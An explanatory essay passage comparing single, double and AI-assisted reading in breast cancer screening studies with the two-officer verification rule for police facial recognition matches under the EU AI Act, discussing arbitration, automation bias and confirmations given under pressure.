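After the meetings, 30,242 women were not recalled despite a concern. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 117 of them before the next screening, and the next screening found it in another 277. Some of those cancers may not have been visible the first time. Even if all were visible, recalling everyone would have meant about 77 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with between six and seven recalls per cancer under the existing system.

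Arbitration can keep much of the second reader's benefit without many more false alarms. In a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, first readers alone caught 63.7 per cent of cancers, while double reading with arbitration caught 73.9 per cent. Both methods correctly cleared about 98 per cent of women without cancer.

A police force couldn't copy this approach and expect the same results. The third radiologist can compare a woman's X-rays with her earlier ones, and if she is recalled, later tests show who was right. An officer settling the disagreement between Adams and Baker about the man in the grey jacket may have only the same two pictures they had.

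### When the AI is one of the two readers

Some clinics are considering replacing one human reader with AI. This would make disagreements more common, so the result depends heavily on how arbitrators handle the AI's objections. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the replacement on past screenings of 45,602 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, settled the cases that needed arbitration.

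The study counted cancers detected up to 39 months after the screening, so no arrangement could have found all of them. The table compares letting the arbitrators decide with recalling a woman whenever either reader had a concern.

| | Cancers caught, either reader | Cancers caught, after arbitration | Healthy women recalled, either reader | Healthy women recalled, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
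| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| One human reader and AI | 65.4% | 49.2% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI added nearly ten percentage points to the share of cancers caught, but arbitration removed almost all of that gain. In 93 cases, the arbitrators overruled the AI when it had flagged a woman who had cancer or later developed it, though the AI had marked the right place in only about half of these cases. They also correctly overruled it in 2,307 cases, about 25 for each mistake. So many false alarms may have led them to dismiss some of the real ones.

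At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the number of arbitrated cases also rose, from 891 to 2,158. Total reading time there would still have fallen by 36 per cent, because the AI had replaced half of the ordinary readings. This assumes that arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

Another study also suggests that radiologists readily contradict AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check first readings by AI or by colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. But the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Radiologists corrected 63 per cent of its false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 per cent of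 those about harmless lumps. A false face match is more like a false alarm about a lump, since nothing about it is obviously wrong.

### One reader or two, depending on the risk

Clinics can also decide which cases get a second reader before anyone has disagreed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

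The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists switched on after reading the X-rays without them. The second radiologist could see the first one's verdict.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, found that only 7.2 per cent of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10, and that the total number of readings fell by 44 per cent. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that radiologists with AI support still detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent with standard double reading. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Cancers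 that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

The second reader could concentrate on so few women because the software had placed most of those with cancer in one small group. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the 2,875 with a score of 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. The 30,464 with scores of 1 to 7 accounted for six. A second reading of those 30,464 women's X-rays would probably have found very few more cancers, but the count leaves out cancers that nobody noticed, and a radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully.

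The trial doesn't show that one reader is better than two. The AI group had fewer second readings, but its readers also had the scores and marks, and the improvement may have come entirely from those. A third group, with AI support and two readers for every woman, would have shown how many cancers the clinics missed by dropping the second reader.

### Two people looking at the same marks

Radiologists in the Swedish trial did not always follow the software. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of that group.

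Lång and colleagues concluded that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because false alarms did not increase. But false alarms can only reveal commission errors. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer because the software gave it a low score of 3 makes an omission error, which doesn't raise the false alarm rate. The higher share of cancers detected suggests that the AI prevented more misses than it caused, but it doesn't show how many it caused.

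The trial also did not measure whether two radiologists who see the same marks make the same mistakes. That would require recording each radiologist's separate verdict, with and without the marks, and counting the errors they shared. The second radiologist in the trial saw the first one's verdict as well as the AI's, so a count of shared errors could not have separated the two influences.

In another study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. Worryingly, they caught fewer cancers with AI support, though they also raised fewer false alarms.

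| | Cancers flagged | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 84% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 78% | 85% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With the AI's help, the radiologists' results moved closer to the AI's on both measures. Two radiologists influenced this way would probably both miss more of the cases the AI missed. At the station, the software would push both officers towards "yes".

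One alternative is to hide the AI's opinion from the human readers until they have finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this. Two radiologists read the X-rays without seeing the AI's results, and any examination the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A police force can't do quite the same with the software that raised the alert, but it could run a different algorithm and reveal the result only after both officers had answered.

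### Which alerts deserve more checking?

The Swedish software sorted every woman who came for screening, whereas Adams sees only the alerts that remain after the station software has filtered out nearly everyone who walked past. To choose which alerts need more checking, the force would have to estimate which are most likely to be wrong. It might look for scores just above the threshold, blurred frames, or matches that a different algorithm rejects.

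Ten of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts were false. Suppose that eight of those ten were in the lowest-scoring fifth of alerts, and that the first officer missed 30 per cent of false matches. A second officer who checked every alert would stop about two of the false matches the first had missed, but would wrongly reject about 98 true ones the first had accepted. A second officer who checked only the lowest-scoring fifth would stop 1.7 of the missed false matches on average, four-fifths as many, and would wrongly reject about 19 true ones.

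Nobody has published evidence that false alerts cluster this way. The brothers' faces might produce a high score, and then the second officer would never see the match that most needed checking. Before relying on scores, a force would need to compare them with the outcomes of past alerts, which could take years because so few alerts are false.

Extra checks also yield less as they spread to less suspicious cases. In the British GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI sent 1,345 additional examinations to human arbitrators, who recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. A stricter setting would have sent 896 and still flagged 10 of the 11 cancers.

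The EU AI Act doesn't let a police force drop the second check for alerts that look safe, because Article 14(5) applies to every match on which the police act. But the force could add a third check for doubtful alerts. A country that exempted its police from the two-person rule could also keep the second check only for doubtful alerts.

### When Adams says yes and Baker says no

A split verdict leaves the police one confirmation short, so they can't act on the match, but Article 14(5) does not require them to drop it. They could look for a clearer image, ask someone else to check the match, or ask Baker to reconsider.

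If the police rely on the literal reading and count a third officer's "yes", the number of false matches that pass would rise from nine in 100 to 22. It would rise further if the force kept asking officers until two had said yes. With up to four officers, 35 false matches would get two confirmations, more than the 30 that one officer working alone would pass, and with up to five, 47 would. A force that prefers arbitration to unanimity should therefore fix the number of officers in advance.

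Asking Baker to reconsider raises a different problem. Suppose Adams, his sergeant, tells him he is holding everyone up, and Baker presses "confirm" without looking again. Baker's own verification led him to say no, and he changed his answer because of what Adams said. The police could still argue that two people verified the match separately and that both have now confirmed it. If "separately" applies to confirming as well as verifying, however, the match has only one separate confirmation.

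The stricter reading fits the clause better. If a second confirmation given under pressure were valid, the police could satisfy the rule whenever the dissenter was junior enough to give in. Accepting such confirmations would also undermine the requirement that both checkers have authority.

Persuasion is harder to judge than pressure. Adams might point out a small scar that appears in both pictures, and Baker might look again, find it and change his mind for a good reason. Baker would then have verified the match himself, but Adams would have told him where to look and what to conclude. A Norwegian consensus meeting works similarly. A joint "yes" reached this way would have fitted the 2021 draft better than the final wording.

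A force could avoid most of these disputes by having the software lock both officers' first answers before they talk. They could still discuss a disagreement to learn from it or to decide what further evidence to look for. If another camera gave them a clear view of the jaw, each could examine the new picture alone and record a new verdict. The log would then contain both rounds of answers and the picture that prompted the second.
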